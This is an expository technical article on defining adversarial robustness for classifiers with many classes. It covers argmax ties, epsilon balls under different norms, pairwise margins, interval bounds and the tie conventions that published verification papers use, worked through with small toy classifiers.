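# Defining robustness for classifiers with many classes: highest-score predictions, ties, and labels that stay fixed around an input

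## Scores, predicted labels and neighbourhoods: the two-class and many-class definitions

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute a number for each class and predict the class with the largest number. A classifier is robust at an input if it makes the same prediction for every input within a small distance ε of it. Researchers write programs that try to prove such claims, but a proof is only as useful as the definition of robustness it uses. The two-class definition is short and fairly hard to get wrong, but an equally short definition for three or more classes leaves several decisions open. The most awkward is what the classifier predicts when two classes share the largest number.

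The interest in small distances comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough for the network to put them in a different class. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported them in 2014, and the problem is still open. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a standard image network that classifies 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly. When an attacker may shift every pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range, its accuracy drops to 0%. Special training partly helps. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares defended models on the same task, and the most robust one classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack. Accuracy under attack is measured by running known attacks, so it is an upper bound that a stronger attack could lower.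 A proof of robustness has to cover every point of the neighbourhood, including those no attack has tried.

### Scores, argmax and softmax

Given an input x, a network with K classes outputs a score fᵢ(x) for each class i. The predicted class is the argmax, the class with the largest score. If two or more classes share the largest score, there is a tie, and the argmax is a set of classes rather than a single class. Equal scores below the largest don't affect the prediction.

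A toy classifier of road signs is enough to try the definitions on. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has three classes: stop (class 1), yield (class 2) and speed limit (class 3). The scores are

f₁(x) = x₁ + x₂,  f₂(x) = x₁,  f₃(x) = 0.5.

At the input (1, 1) the scores are 2, 1 and 0.5, so the prediction is "stop". Real sign classifiers are more complex, but readers can check everything about this one by hand.

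Many networks pass their scores through a final softmax step, which replaces each score by its exponential divided by the sum of all K exponentials. The results are positive and add up to 1, so people often read them as probabilities. In the toy case, 2, 1 and 0.5 become roughly 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, including ties, because the exponential is strictly increasing and every class has the same denominator. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) states that this holds at every temperature, a positive constant that divides the scores before the exponential. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that finding the predicted class does not require computing softmax. A definition of robustness that depends only on the argmax is therefore the same whether "score" means the number before softmax or after it.

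Softmax does change the gaps between scores. A lead of 1 for "stop" over "yield" shrinks to about 0.40, so anyone who describes the size of a lead has to say which scores they mean. The argument about order also assumes exact arithmetic. With limited precision, softmax saturates, and *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) proves that once the top output has rounded to 1, raising the top score further has no effect. Rounding can also create a tie between different raw scores. In 32-bit arithmetic, softmax turns scores of 0 and 10⁻¹⁰ into 0.5 and 0.5, although the format can represent the two scores as different numbers.

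### Distances and the ε-ball

"Close" needs a measure of distance, and two are common. The ℓ∞ distance between two inputs is the largest change in any single coordinate. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean one, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ε-ball around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. Definition 7.1 of Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, uses ℓ∞:

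R_ε(x) = { z : ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε }.

The ball includes its boundary because the definition uses "≤". An ℓ∞ ball is a box, since each coordinate can change by up to ε independently. An ℓ2 ball is round, since the squared changes across all coordinates must sum to at most ε².

The choice of distance can decide whether a robustness claim is true, so a value of ε means little unless the distance is named. With ε = 0.9 around the input (1, 1), the ℓ∞ ball contains the corner (0.1, 0.1), where the scores are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 and the prediction is "speed limit", so the classifier is not robust under ℓ∞. It is robust under ℓ2, because that corner is about 1.27 from the input, outside the ℓ2 ball, and the prediction is "stop" everywhere inside the ball. The gap between the two distances can grow with the number of coordinates. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes,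 has 3,072 numbers per image. Moving all of them by 8/255, the limit in the ℓ∞ benchmark, covers an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. The ℓ2 benchmark that Bunzel reports for the same images allows a distance of only 0.5, but an attacker may change a single number by that full amount, which is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

### Two classes: one score and a threshold

For two classes a single output is enough. Wang and colleagues take a continuous function f with one real output and compare it with 0.5. An output below 0.5 means one class, and an output of at least 0.5 means the other. Their Definition 7.2 then calls f ε-robust on a set M of inputs if, for every x in M and every z in the ε-ball of x,

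f(x) < 0.5 if and only if f(z) < 0.5.

In practice M is usually a finite set of test images. If it has one member, the definition describes robustness at that input. The "if and only if" covers both classes because it requires every point in the ball to score on the same side of the threshold as the centre. A score equal to the threshold counts as above it.

The definition is slightly asymmetric because a score of exactly 0.5 belongs to the upper class. If f(x) = 0.7, f can still be robust at x when the ball contains points where f equals 0.5, but if f(x) = 0.3, a single such point means that f is not robust at x.

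### Many classes: the same argmax across the ball

The many-class version is in an appendix of the same paper. There f returns one value per class, class(f(x)) stands for the argmax of those values, and the authors write "We assume there are no ties." Definition A.4 calls f ε-robust on M if, for every x in M and every x′ in the ε-ball of x,

class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

This requirement is label invariance. It compares each point of the ball with the centre, and so it also forces any two points of the ball to have the same label. (When the appendix repeats the definition of the ball it drops the ∞ from the norm. Since the sentence only recalls Definition 7.1, ℓ∞ is the natural reading.)

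Nearly the same definition appears across the field. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) states it for all ℓp distances, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, states it for ℓ2. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives it as a formal specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. These papers agree only on the equation between two argmaxes. When classes tie for the highest score, the argmax is a set of labels rather than a single prediction, and the equation alone does not specify how to handle that case.

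Let s be the single output from Definition 7.2, and give the upper class the score s and the lower class the score 1 − s. The upper class has the larger score when s > 1 − s, which is the same as s > 0.5. The lower class has the larger score when s < 0.5, and the scores are equal when s = 0.5. This holds even if s is outside the range 0 to 1, as it can be because Wang and colleagues let f take any real value. Away from 0.5, then, "same argmax" and "same side of the threshold" are the same condition. At 0.5, the threshold assigns the point to the upper class, whereas the argmax contains both classes. The words "at least" in "at least 0.5" are therefore a tie rule, which the argmax lacks.

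So with K = 2, Definition A.4 fully reduces to Definition 7.2 only with the added rule that ties go to the upper class. Listing that class first and predicting the first of the tied classes implements this rule. Without such a rule, the two definitions match only where f does not equal 0.5. Wang and colleagues assume that f does not take this value in their two-class proof that provably robust networks exist.

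A network with two scores, a and b, can also be converted into one with a single score and a threshold. Softmax gives the first class the value 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b))), which is at least 0.5 exactly when a is at least b.

With three or more classes, a softmax value above 0.5 is sufficient for a class to be predicted, because the other values sum to less than 0.5, but it is not necessary. If the values are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the first class is predicted even though its value is below 0.5. Requiring the predicted class to stay above 0.5 throughout the ball is therefore a stronger condition than label invariance, which requires only that its score stay higher than each other class's score.

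### Interval bounds

Any ε-ball with ε > 0 contains infinitely many points, so a program cannot test them one by one. Interval bounds instead give two numbers for each score, one that the score never falls below in the ball and one that it never exceeds. The program starts with an interval for each input coordinate and passes the intervals through the network layer by layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sets out the step for a layer of weighted sums: the midpoints of the intervals go through the layer as an ordinary input would, and the half-widths go through with every weight replaced by its absolute value and no constant added. An increasing activation function, such as the common ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero), is applied to both ends of each interval. In the road-sign example with an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.25 around (1, 1), "stop" has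 a score between 1.5 and 2.5, "yield" between 0.75 and 1.25, and "speed limit" exactly 0.5. The lowest possible score for "stop" is higher than the highest possible score for either rival, so the label is "stop" throughout the ball. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalisation of neural networks in the proof language Lean, includes a theorem of this type for any number of classes. At radius 0.5 the intervals for "stop" and "yield" become [1, 3] and [0.5, 1.5]. Because they overlap, they do not prove that the label stays fixed, although it does. The scores of both classes contain x₁ and so rise and fall together, but two separate intervals do not record this link. Failing to prove robustness with interval bounds therefore does not show that a classifier lacks it.

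### What a robustness claim has to settle

The claim that a classifier "keeps its label within ε" can mean different things, depending on which rival classes are considered, how the ball around the input is defined, how ties are handled, what arithmetic is used, and which label must stay fixed.

The predicted class has one rival in a two-class problem and K − 1 rivals in a K-class problem. Definition A.4 counts a switch to any rival as a failure. A user may need only a weaker claim that covers some of the rivals, since reading a stop sign as a speed limit is presumably worse than reading it as a yield sign, but the claim must then name the rivals it covers. It is not safe to leave out a rival because its score is low at the centre. At (1, 1), "speed limit" has the lowest score of the three classes, but it is the first to overtake "stop" as the ℓ∞ ball grows.

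A robustness claim must specify the ball's distance, its ε and whether the ball includes its boundary. It must also specify how to treat points that are not valid inputs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a ball around an image with a pure white pixel extends past 1, where there are no images. Definition 7.1 allows this, but Definition 7.2 evaluates f only on a bounded domain, so the two are compatible only if the ball stays inside that domain or the claim restricts the ball to it. Stored images have pixel values that are whole multiples of 1/255, so a claim about all real-valued points is stronger than one about images that a file can hold. Murray searches separately for real-valued counterexamples and for counterexamples that a file can hold.

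At ε = 0.75, the closed ℓ∞ ball around (1, 1) just reaches the point (0.25, 0.25), where "stop" and "speed limit" both score 0.5. The classifier is robust at this ε if the first tied class in the list wins, but not if the last one does. Lezeau and Lotz (2026), in *Tubular Neighbourhoods of Pfaffian Sets and Applications to Neural Networks*, let ties break arbitrarily. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) assumes only that the top score is unique at the centre, which is much weaker than assuming there are no ties anywhere.

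Most proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at almost every step. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) therefore distinguishes the theoretical network from the deployed one, and *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves a floating-point version of the theorem of Wang and colleagues. Wurm (2024) points out in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that with certain activation functions, it may be impossible to compute which of two scores is larger, even in exact arithmetic.

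The label that must stay fixed can be the network's prediction at the centre, as in Definition A.4, or a class specified in advance. Wurm defines the second version, and also one that requires only that the same class be the argmax throughout the ball. This last version is equivalent to label invariance, because the ball includes its centre, so the class must be the one predicted there. Salvatore and colleagues fix the true class instead, so the prediction must also be correct. If the sign at (1, 1) is a yield sign, the toy classifier satisfies Definition A.4 at ε = 0.5 but fails the true-class version, because its prediction at the centre is already wrong.

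## Turning a fixed label into conditions on pairs of scores

Interval bounds failed on the road-sign classifier at radius 0.5 because they treat each score separately. Subtracting the "yield" score from the "stop" score before computing bounds cancels the x₁ they share, leaving (x₁ + x₂) − x₁ = x₂. This difference is at least 0.5 throughout the ball, so "stop" always scores higher than "yield" there. The difference is called the pairwise margin between the two classes, and it lets us split a claim about many classes into several claims about two classes each.

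### One condition for each rival

Suppose a classifier predicts class i at x, without a tie. For a rival class j, the pairwise margin at a point z is

mⱼ(z) = fᵢ(z) − fⱼ(z).

The label is i throughout the ε-ball if the margin mⱼ(z) > 0 for every z in the ball and every rival j. With K classes, that makes K − 1 conditions. If a margin falls to exactly zero, the outcome depends on the tie rule. The rivals don't need to be compared with one another, so although ten classes form 45 pairs, only the nine that include the predicted class matter. If the predicted class is "stop", the order of "yield" and "speed limit" doesn't affect the label as long as both score below "stop".

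The worst input can also differ from one condition to another, so a program can search for each one separately. Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022) do this in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, for networks that multiply their inputs together instead of using activation functions. For each rival class, they minimise the predicted class's score minus the rival's over all allowed inputs. A minimum above zero, or a positive lower bound on it, rules that rival out.

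Each rival has its own pairwise radius rⱼ, the least upper bound of the ε for which mⱼ stays above zero in the ball. A larger ball only adds points, so the condition for rival j holds at every ε below rⱼ and fails at every ε above it. All K − 1 conditions hold together only up to the smallest of these values, and so the robustness radius at x is

r = min rⱼ, taken over all rivals j.

A rival class whose score never reaches the predicted class's score has an infinite radius and does not affect the minimum. *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier* (Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues, 2020) defines the radius as the largest ε at which the label stays fixed, whereas *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls any such ε "a radius". A radius in the latter sense may be far below the largest one.

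### The distance to a rival when scores are affine

A score is affine if it is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, fₖ(x) = wₖ·x + bₖ. Deep networks are not affine, but the affine case has an exact answer, and many methods for deep networks build on it. When the input moves by δ, the margin becomes

mⱼ(x + δ) = mⱼ(x) + (wᵢ − wⱼ)·δ.

If δ has length at most ε, Hölder's inequality limits how far the last term can fall: |v·δ| ≤ ‖v‖_q ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε‖v‖_q whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1. For every v, some δ attains this limit. The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values, because the δ in an ℓ∞ ball that lowers the term most shifts every coordinate by ε in the direction that lowers it, and these effects add up.

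The lowest margin in the ball is therefore exactly mⱼ(x) − ε‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖_q. It reaches zero at

rⱼ = mⱼ(x) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖_q.

The numerator is the predicted class's score minus the other class's score, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which that difference can shrink as the input changes. If the two classes have the same weights, the difference is constant and the radius is infinite.

For p = 2 this is the school formula for the distance from a point to a plane. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, were early to use it for classifiers with many classes. They described the region where one affine score is highest as a polyhedron whose faces are boundaries with rival classes, so the smallest label-changing move goes to the nearest face. They also gave the dual-norm version for other distances. For a deep network, their algorithm replaces the scores with affine approximations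 at the current point, steps to the nearest face of the resulting polyhedron, and repeats until the label changes. The total move may not be the smallest that changes the label, as *DeepFool* notes and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) examines further. Its length is therefore an upper bound on the radius, while a certificate gives a lower bound.

### The runner-up need not be the nearest rival

A second toy classifier has two inputs and three classes, A, B and C, with scores

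f_A(x) = 2,  f_B(x) = 1 + 0.3x₁ − 0.4x₂,  f_C(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂.

At the origin, A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0, so the classifier predicts A. The margin over B is 1, and the weight difference is (−0.3, 0.4), with ℓ2 norm 0.5 and ℓ1 norm 0.7. The margin over C is 2, but the weight difference is (−3, −4), with ℓ2 norm 5 and ℓ1 norm 7.

| Rival | Margin at the origin | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
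|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1/0.5 = 2 | 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 |
| C | 2 | 2/5 = 0.4 | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 |

C starts twice as far below A as B does, but its score can rise ten times as fast, so the third-placed class sets the radius under both distances. The nearest ℓ2 boundary point is (0.24, 0.32), where A and C both score 2 and B scores 0.944. Checking only the runner-up would give an ℓ2 radius of 2, five times the correct value. This mistake is impossible with two classes, because the runner-up is the only rival.

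The order of the rivals can also depend on how distance is measured. For the road-sign classifier at (1, 1), "speed limit" is the nearest rival under ℓ∞, but "yield" is nearer under ℓ2, at a distance of 1 compared with about 1.06 for "speed limit".

The word "margin" can be confusing because it can mean a gap between scores or a distance between inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, calls the first "class margin" and the second "input margin". The distinction also matters in training because widening the gap between the top two scores does not necessarily push the boundary further from the input, as *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) points out.

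A sound method can use the runner-up alone if it assumes a worst-case speed for every rival. Brau and colleagues do this with a Lipschitz constant L, a bound on how much the whole list of scores can change per unit of change in the input. Under ℓ2, no rival can close its gap faster than √2·L, and the runner-up has the smallest gap, so dividing that gap by √2·L gives a safe radius. For the toy classifier, L is about 5.00, which gives 1/(5.00 × 1.41) ≈ 0.141. This radius is safe but well below the exact value of 0.4, because the calculation combines B's small gap with C's high speed. Using a separate constant for each pair avoids this and here gives the exact radius, the smaller of 1/0.5 and 2/5. Murray checks each rival against its own constant for this reason.

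Giraudon and colleagues try to compute the ℓ2 radius from the loss for logistic regression, which applies softmax to affine scores. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's softmax value. With two classes, −log(e^loss − 1) equals the margin, so dividing it by the norm of the weight difference gives the exact radius. With K classes, e^loss − 1 is a sum of K − 1 terms, one for each rival, so the loss alone no longer determines any single margin. In Proposition 3.2, they claim instead that for some rival m, the radius is at least −log((e^loss − 1)/(K − 1)) and at most −log(e^loss − 1), both divided by the norm of the difference between the correct class's weights and m's.

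For more than two classes, the printed lower bound is larger than the printed upper bound. Swapping them does not fix the claim. In the toy classifier, the swapped range is 0.137 to 0.276 if m is C and 1.37 to 2.76 if m is B, and neither contains the true radius of 0.4. A correct version needs the nearest rival for the lower bound and the runner-up for the upper bound. This gives a range of 0.137 to 2.76, which contains the true radius but is too wide to be very informative.

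Real image classifiers seem to have several wrong classes close to a given image. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and searched around each one for the nearest point where the label changes. They then repeated the search many times, each time in a direction at right angles to all earlier ones, and recorded which classes appeared. Training on attacked images spread the nearby labels more evenly for eight of the ten original classes. Their search accepts any wrong class, unlike attacks that aim only at the second-most-likely one.

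### What the choice of distance does to the claim

Because the formula uses the dual norm, the choice of distance changes how weight differences count. Under ℓ∞ the formula sums their absolute values, so many small differences can bring a rival close. Under ℓ1, where the total change across all coordinates is at most ε, only the largest absolute value counts. The ℓ1 radius of the toy classifier is 2/4 = 0.5, again set by C.

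A certificate for one distance can be converted to another, but the guarantee often becomes much weaker. An ℓ∞ certificate carries over to ℓ2 at the same ε, because the ℓ2 ball fits inside the ℓ∞ ball. In the other direction, ε must be divided by the square root of the number of input coordinates. This loses little for the toy classifier, where the ℓ2 radius of 0.4 converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.283 and the true value is 0.286. For a CIFAR-10 image the factor is about 55, so an ℓ2 certificate at 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 2.3/255.

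Some claims limit how many pixels change rather than how much they change. *FocusBranch* (2026) requires the same label on every image that differs from the original in at most ε pixels, where ε is a whole number. Researchers call this set of images an ℓ0 ball, although ℓ0 is not a true norm and the dual-norm formula does not apply. The claim also needs a limit on pixel values. Without one, changing x₁ alone to any value above 2/3 makes C win in the toy classifier. Once each pixel has a range, an affine margin again has an exact minimum, which is its value at the original image minus the sum of the ε largest drops that individual pixels can cause within their ranges.

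### Keeping the ball inside the valid range

Many claims about images restrict the ball to pixel values from 0 to 1, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues define their neighbourhood this way. Under ℓ∞, each coordinate then runs from the larger of 0 and x − ε to the smaller of 1 and x + ε. The result is still a box, so a program can still compute the exact minimum of an affine margin one coordinate at a time. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) handles other input constraints similarly, by taking its bound only over the part of the ball that satisfies them. *No Soundness in the Real World* instead allows every real-valued input.

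Clipping the ball removes points, so the radius can only stay the same or grow. A proof for the full ball therefore also covers the clipped ball, but a counterexample outside the valid range does not refute a claim about images. Suppose the two inputs of the toy classifier must be between 0 and 1. From the origin, x₁ can rise to 1 but x₂ cannot fall, so B never scores above 1.3 and can never overtake A. B's pairwise radius goes from 2 to infinity. The nearest boundary point with C is already inside the valid range, so the overall radius is still 0.4.

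The effect is largest for ℓ1. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, use an ℓ1 limit of 12 for CIFAR-10, much larger than the usual limits for ℓ2 and ℓ∞. An unclipped ℓ1 attack on an affine margin would change one coordinate by 12, but each coordinate can move by at most 1. The best valid attack moves the most influential coordinate to the end of its range, then the next, until the total change reaches 12. For a random image, Croce and Hein's analysis implies that this attack changes more than 24 coordinates on average. Earlier attacks stayed inside the valid range but used an approximation that could not reach parts of it. Stronger attacks that search the correct set of allowed inputs showed that previous work had overestimated ℓ1 robustness.

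Clipping also affects average boundary distances. Paiton and colleagues measured these distances along random directions and kept only boundary points within the pixel range. They found such points in at least 40% of the directions for the ordinarily trained network and at least 60% for the one trained on attacked images. An average over these points leaves out every direction in which no valid image changes the label, so it doesn't measure how robust the network is in a typical direction.

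### Inputs on an 8-bit grid

Because stored pixel values are multiples of 1/255, a label change at a real-valued point may vanish when that point is rounded to the nearest stored image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes an attack that searches over real numbers, rounds the result, and searches nearby grid points if rounding has weakened the attack. The paper reports that rounding rarely matters when pixels change by 10% of their range but can matter for much smaller changes. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) tested 20 public attack tools and found that 14 lost some of their success after rounding. For eight of them, the drop exceeded 50%.

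The grid affects certificates much as clipping does, because both remove points from the ball. In the toy classifier, the ℓ∞ radius of 2/7 is about 72.9/255. Raising both inputs by 72/255 takes C to 1.976, and raising them by 73/255 takes it to 2.004, so the radius on the grid is 73/255, a tiny increase from 0.2857 to 0.2863. If the inputs were multiples of 0.25, the radius would rise to 0.5, because C reaches only 1.75 at the first step.

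The grid also makes some values of ε equivalent. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 around a stored image contains the same stored images as one of radius 8.9/255. This set is finite, but checking every image in it is infeasible. Each of the 3,072 numbers in an image can take up to 17 values, which gives up to 17^3,072 images. Some data has no grid. Murray gives the example of HIGGS, a dataset of tabular measurements, for which a grid-only claim is not available.

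### Distance to the tie set

Lezeau and Lotz ask how often the radius is small when the input is random. They measure the Euclidean distance from an input to the tie set Σ, the set of all inputs where two or more classes tie for the highest score. In the toy classifier, A and B both score 2 at (10/3, 0), but C scores 10 there, so the point is not in Σ.

Their condition number compares this distance with the distance from a reference point p:

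κₚ(x) = ‖x − p‖ / dist(x, Σ).

A large condition number means that a change small relative to ‖x − p‖ can make the class lose its lead. If p is the origin in the toy classifier, the condition number is 0.2/0.2 = 1 halfway from p to the nearest tie, and it rises to 0.36/0.04 = 9 at nine tenths of the way.

Lezeau and Lotz prove an upper bound on the probability that a random input has a condition number above t. The random input can be uniform in any ball around p or follow a Gaussian distribution centred on p. For a network with one hidden layer of w sigmoid units (the sigmoid is a smooth S-shaped activation function), rational weights in that layer and affine outputs, the bound is

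P(κₚ(X) > t) ≤ K(K − 1)/2 · H · wⁿ / t,

where n is the number of inputs and H depends only on n and on the size of the first-layer weights once a common denominator has turned them into whole numbers. Doubling t halves the bound.

An input in the ball of radius ρ around p can have a condition number above t only if it lies within ρ/t of Σ. The proof bounds the volume of a thin layer around each set where two scores are equal. For small thicknesses, this volume grows in proportion to the thickness, which gives the 1/t in the bound. The proof then adds the bounds for all pairs of classes. A single input needs only K − 1 comparisons because its predicted class is known, but a random input could belong to any class, so the sum includes all K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten classes and 499,500 for a thousand. The sum also includes ties between lower scores, which don't affect the prediction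 but make the bound looser.

The constants are too large for the bound to be useful in practice. With two inputs, ten hidden units, three classes and first-layer weights of −1, 0 or 1, the bound is about 1.58 million divided by t, so it falls below 1 only when t exceeds about 1.58 million. For images, the factor wⁿ has an exponent in the thousands. The result mainly describes how the probability falls as t grows and how it depends on the width of the layer.

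Lezeau and Lotz need an assumption about the score differences to treat distance to a tie as distance to a label change. For example, if two classes have scores x² and 0 for a single real input x, they tie at x = 0, but the first class has the higher score on both sides. The point x = 1 is at distance 1 from the tie, yet no change to x gives the second class the higher score. The difference x² reaches zero without changing sign, and its slope there is zero.

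Their regularity condition excludes such cases by requiring the difference between two scores to have a nonzero gradient wherever the scores are equal. The difference then changes sign at every equality, so points where the rival is ahead lie arbitrarily close to every tie. Since the scores are continuous, any path from one label to another must pass through a tie. The distance to Σ therefore equals the greatest lower bound on the size of a label-changing move. The toy classifier satisfies the condition because every pair of classes has different weights. The theorem requires smooth functions, so it does not cover networks with ReLU activations.

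For a single sigmoid layer, Lezeau and Lotz can drop the regularity condition from the volume estimate if they double the constant, as long as the score difference is not zero everywhere. The estimate still limits how often a random input falls near a point where two scores are equal, but such an input may not be near any point where the other class wins, as with the scores x² and 0.

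## Choosing what counts when two scores are equal

The classifier with classes A, B and C has an ℓ2 radius of 0.4 at the origin. The closed ball of this radius touches the boundary between A and C at a single point, (0.24, 0.32), where both classes score 2. A has the highest score everywhere else in the ball. Whether the classifier is robust at ε = 0.4 therefore depends on how the definition of robustness treats this tie, and published definitions differ.

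### The conventions and how they relate

Suppose the classifier predicts class i at the centre x. The strict requirement is that every pairwise margin mⱼ(z) is above zero at every point z of the ball, so no other class may tie with i. The weak requirement is that every margin is at least zero throughout the ball, so other classes may tie with i but not score higher.

The lowest-index rule resolves a tie by choosing the tied class that comes first in the list. Label invariance then means that the predicted label is i throughout the ball. This requires the margin of i to be positive over every class before it in the list and at least zero over every class after it, at every point in the ball.

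A definition can also require the set of highest-scoring classes to be the same at every point as at the centre. Or it can let the classifier return any of the tied classes.

At ε = 0.4 the toy classifier fails the strict requirement and meets the weak one. It also fails the comparison of sets, because its argmax changes from {A} to {A, C}. Under the lowest-index rule, it is robust exactly when A comes before C in the list of classes. Reordering the list, which could happen if it is alphabetical and the class names are translated into another language, can therefore change whether the network counts as robust even though its scores stay the same.

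Four of these conventions form a chain, from the most demanding to the least:

strict ⇒ same argmax set ⇒ same lowest-index label ⇒ weak.

If the strict requirement holds, the argmax set is {i} at every point, so the set never changes. If the set never changes, neither does its first member. If its first member is always i, then i always has a top score and no margin falls below zero.

None of the implications holds in reverse. If A is first in the list, the toy classifier keeps its lowest-index label at ε = 0.4 although its argmax set changes. If C is first, it meets the weak requirement although its lowest-index label changes. A classifier that scores every class 0 at every input has the same argmax set everywhere but never meets the strict requirement.

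The lowest-index rule falls between the strict and weak requirements, and its strictness depends on where i is in the list. The rule is the same as the weak requirement if i comes first, because i then wins every tie, and the same as the strict requirement if i comes last and loses every tie.

Requiring the label to be i however ties are broken is equivalent to the strict requirement, so arbitrary tie-breaking adds nothing new to the chain. If i alone has the top score at every point, there are no ties to break. If the strict requirement fails at some point z, another class scores at least as high as i there, so some class other than i has a top score at z, and some way of breaking ties returns that class. The much weaker claim that at least one way of breaking ties keeps the label at i is equivalent to the weak requirement, since a tie rule can always favour i.

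### What published definitions use

Definitions written for verification tools are often strict. In *Optimization and Abstraction*, Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019) assign an input to class K only if K scores above every other class, so an input with a tie for the highest score belongs to no class. Their tool, Charon, searches for the input where K's lead over its best rival is smallest and returns it as a counterexample if the lead is zero or less. In a worked example with two classes and two inputs between 0 and 1, a rough approximation of the network's possible outputs includes the score pair (1.2, 1.2), which they count as a violation. In the real network, the intended class leads by at least 0.1 throughout that region, and a finer approximation proves the property.

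Vehicle's *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for a language for writing neural network specifications, uses the same inequality. The network "advises" a label for an image if that label's score is greater than every other label's. The network is robust around an image if it advises the intended label for every valid image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε.

*DualApp* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) begins with label invariance and then describes it as equivalent to positive margins. The equivalence holds under arbitrary tie-breaking, which matches the paper's explanation that a tied input may go to either class. It can fail under a fixed tie rule, since the toy classifier with A first keeps its label at ε = 0.4 although one margin reaches zero.

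In *Robustness quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) make the same choice, but they keep the input fixed and vary the classifier's probability model. The classifier predicts a class ĉ with the highest probability, choosing arbitrarily if several classes share it. The prediction is robust only if ĉ alone has the highest probability under every model in a given neighbourhood of the original, so a prediction made from a tie is never robust. In one version, the neighbourhood contains every mixture of the original model, with weight 1 − ε, and another distribution, with weight ε. Suppose the observed features have a joint probability of 0.3 with the predicted class and 0.1 with the runner-up. At ε = 1/6, a mixture can bring both to 0.25, and their formula gives 1/6 as the smallest ε at which the prediction stops being robust.

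*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) uses the weak requirement. Its formula requires only that the minimum of every margin be at least zero. Right after the formula, the paper states that the true label's score is "always greater" than any other, which the formula does not guarantee.

Wurm writes the condition as arg max = j, which could mean either that j alone has the top score or that j may tie with other classes for it. The proofs use the second meaning. In one proof, Wurm adds up the amounts by which other scores exceed j's, so that a tie adds zero, and treats the classifier as robust if the sum is zero throughout the ball.

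Another of Wurm's proofs would break under the strict requirement. To check whether two networks compute the same function, Wurm builds a third network whose outputs are all the differences between their outputs, the same differences with the sign reversed, and a constant 0. The two networks are equal exactly when no output of the third ever exceeds the constant. But if they are equal, every output is 0 and all the classes tie, so under the strict requirement the check would fail when it should succeed. Wurm uses this step to show that checking the robustness of ReLU networks is at least as hard as every problem in the complexity class co-NP, so proving the same result for the strict requirement would need a different construction.

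A program usually has to return one class, so a specification of actual code needs a tie rule. The ArgMax function in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* finds the best class among all but the last, and keeps it if its score is greater than or equal to the last one's. Ties therefore go to the earlier class, whereas a strict "greater than" would send them to the later one. The robustness specification compares the results of ArgMax at two points, so it defines robustness as lowest-index invariance. The certifier tests a stronger condition, which implies the strict requirement: the lead over each rival must exceed ε times a bound on how fast that lead can change.

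Lezeau and Lotz let ties break arbitrarily, and later also mention a fixed tie-breaking rule. The choice does not affect their results, because the strict radius equals the distance to the tie set under either rule.

Sometimes the formula alone does not make clear how ties are treated. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) writes arg max = y₀, which has the same two possible meanings as Wurm's condition. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* equates two argmaxes, which, read literally, compares whole sets. Wang and colleagues avoid the choice by assuming that ties never occur.

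| Work | Condition | Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | The named class scores above every rival | Strict |
| Vehicle | The intended label scores above every other label | Strict |
| Wu and colleagues | Equal labels, treated as positive margins | Strict |
| Detavernier and De Bock | The argmax is {ĉ} for every nearby model | Strict, for changes to the model |
| *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* | Equal argmaxes | Same set, on a literal reading |
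| *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* | Equal results from ArgMax, which keeps the earlier class on a tie | Lowest-index |
| Lezeau and Lotz | Any class in the argmax may be the label | Arbitrary |
| Baharlouei and colleagues | The minimum of every margin is at least zero | Weak |
| Wurm | arg max = j, where the proofs need only a shared top score | Weak |

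### Open and closed balls

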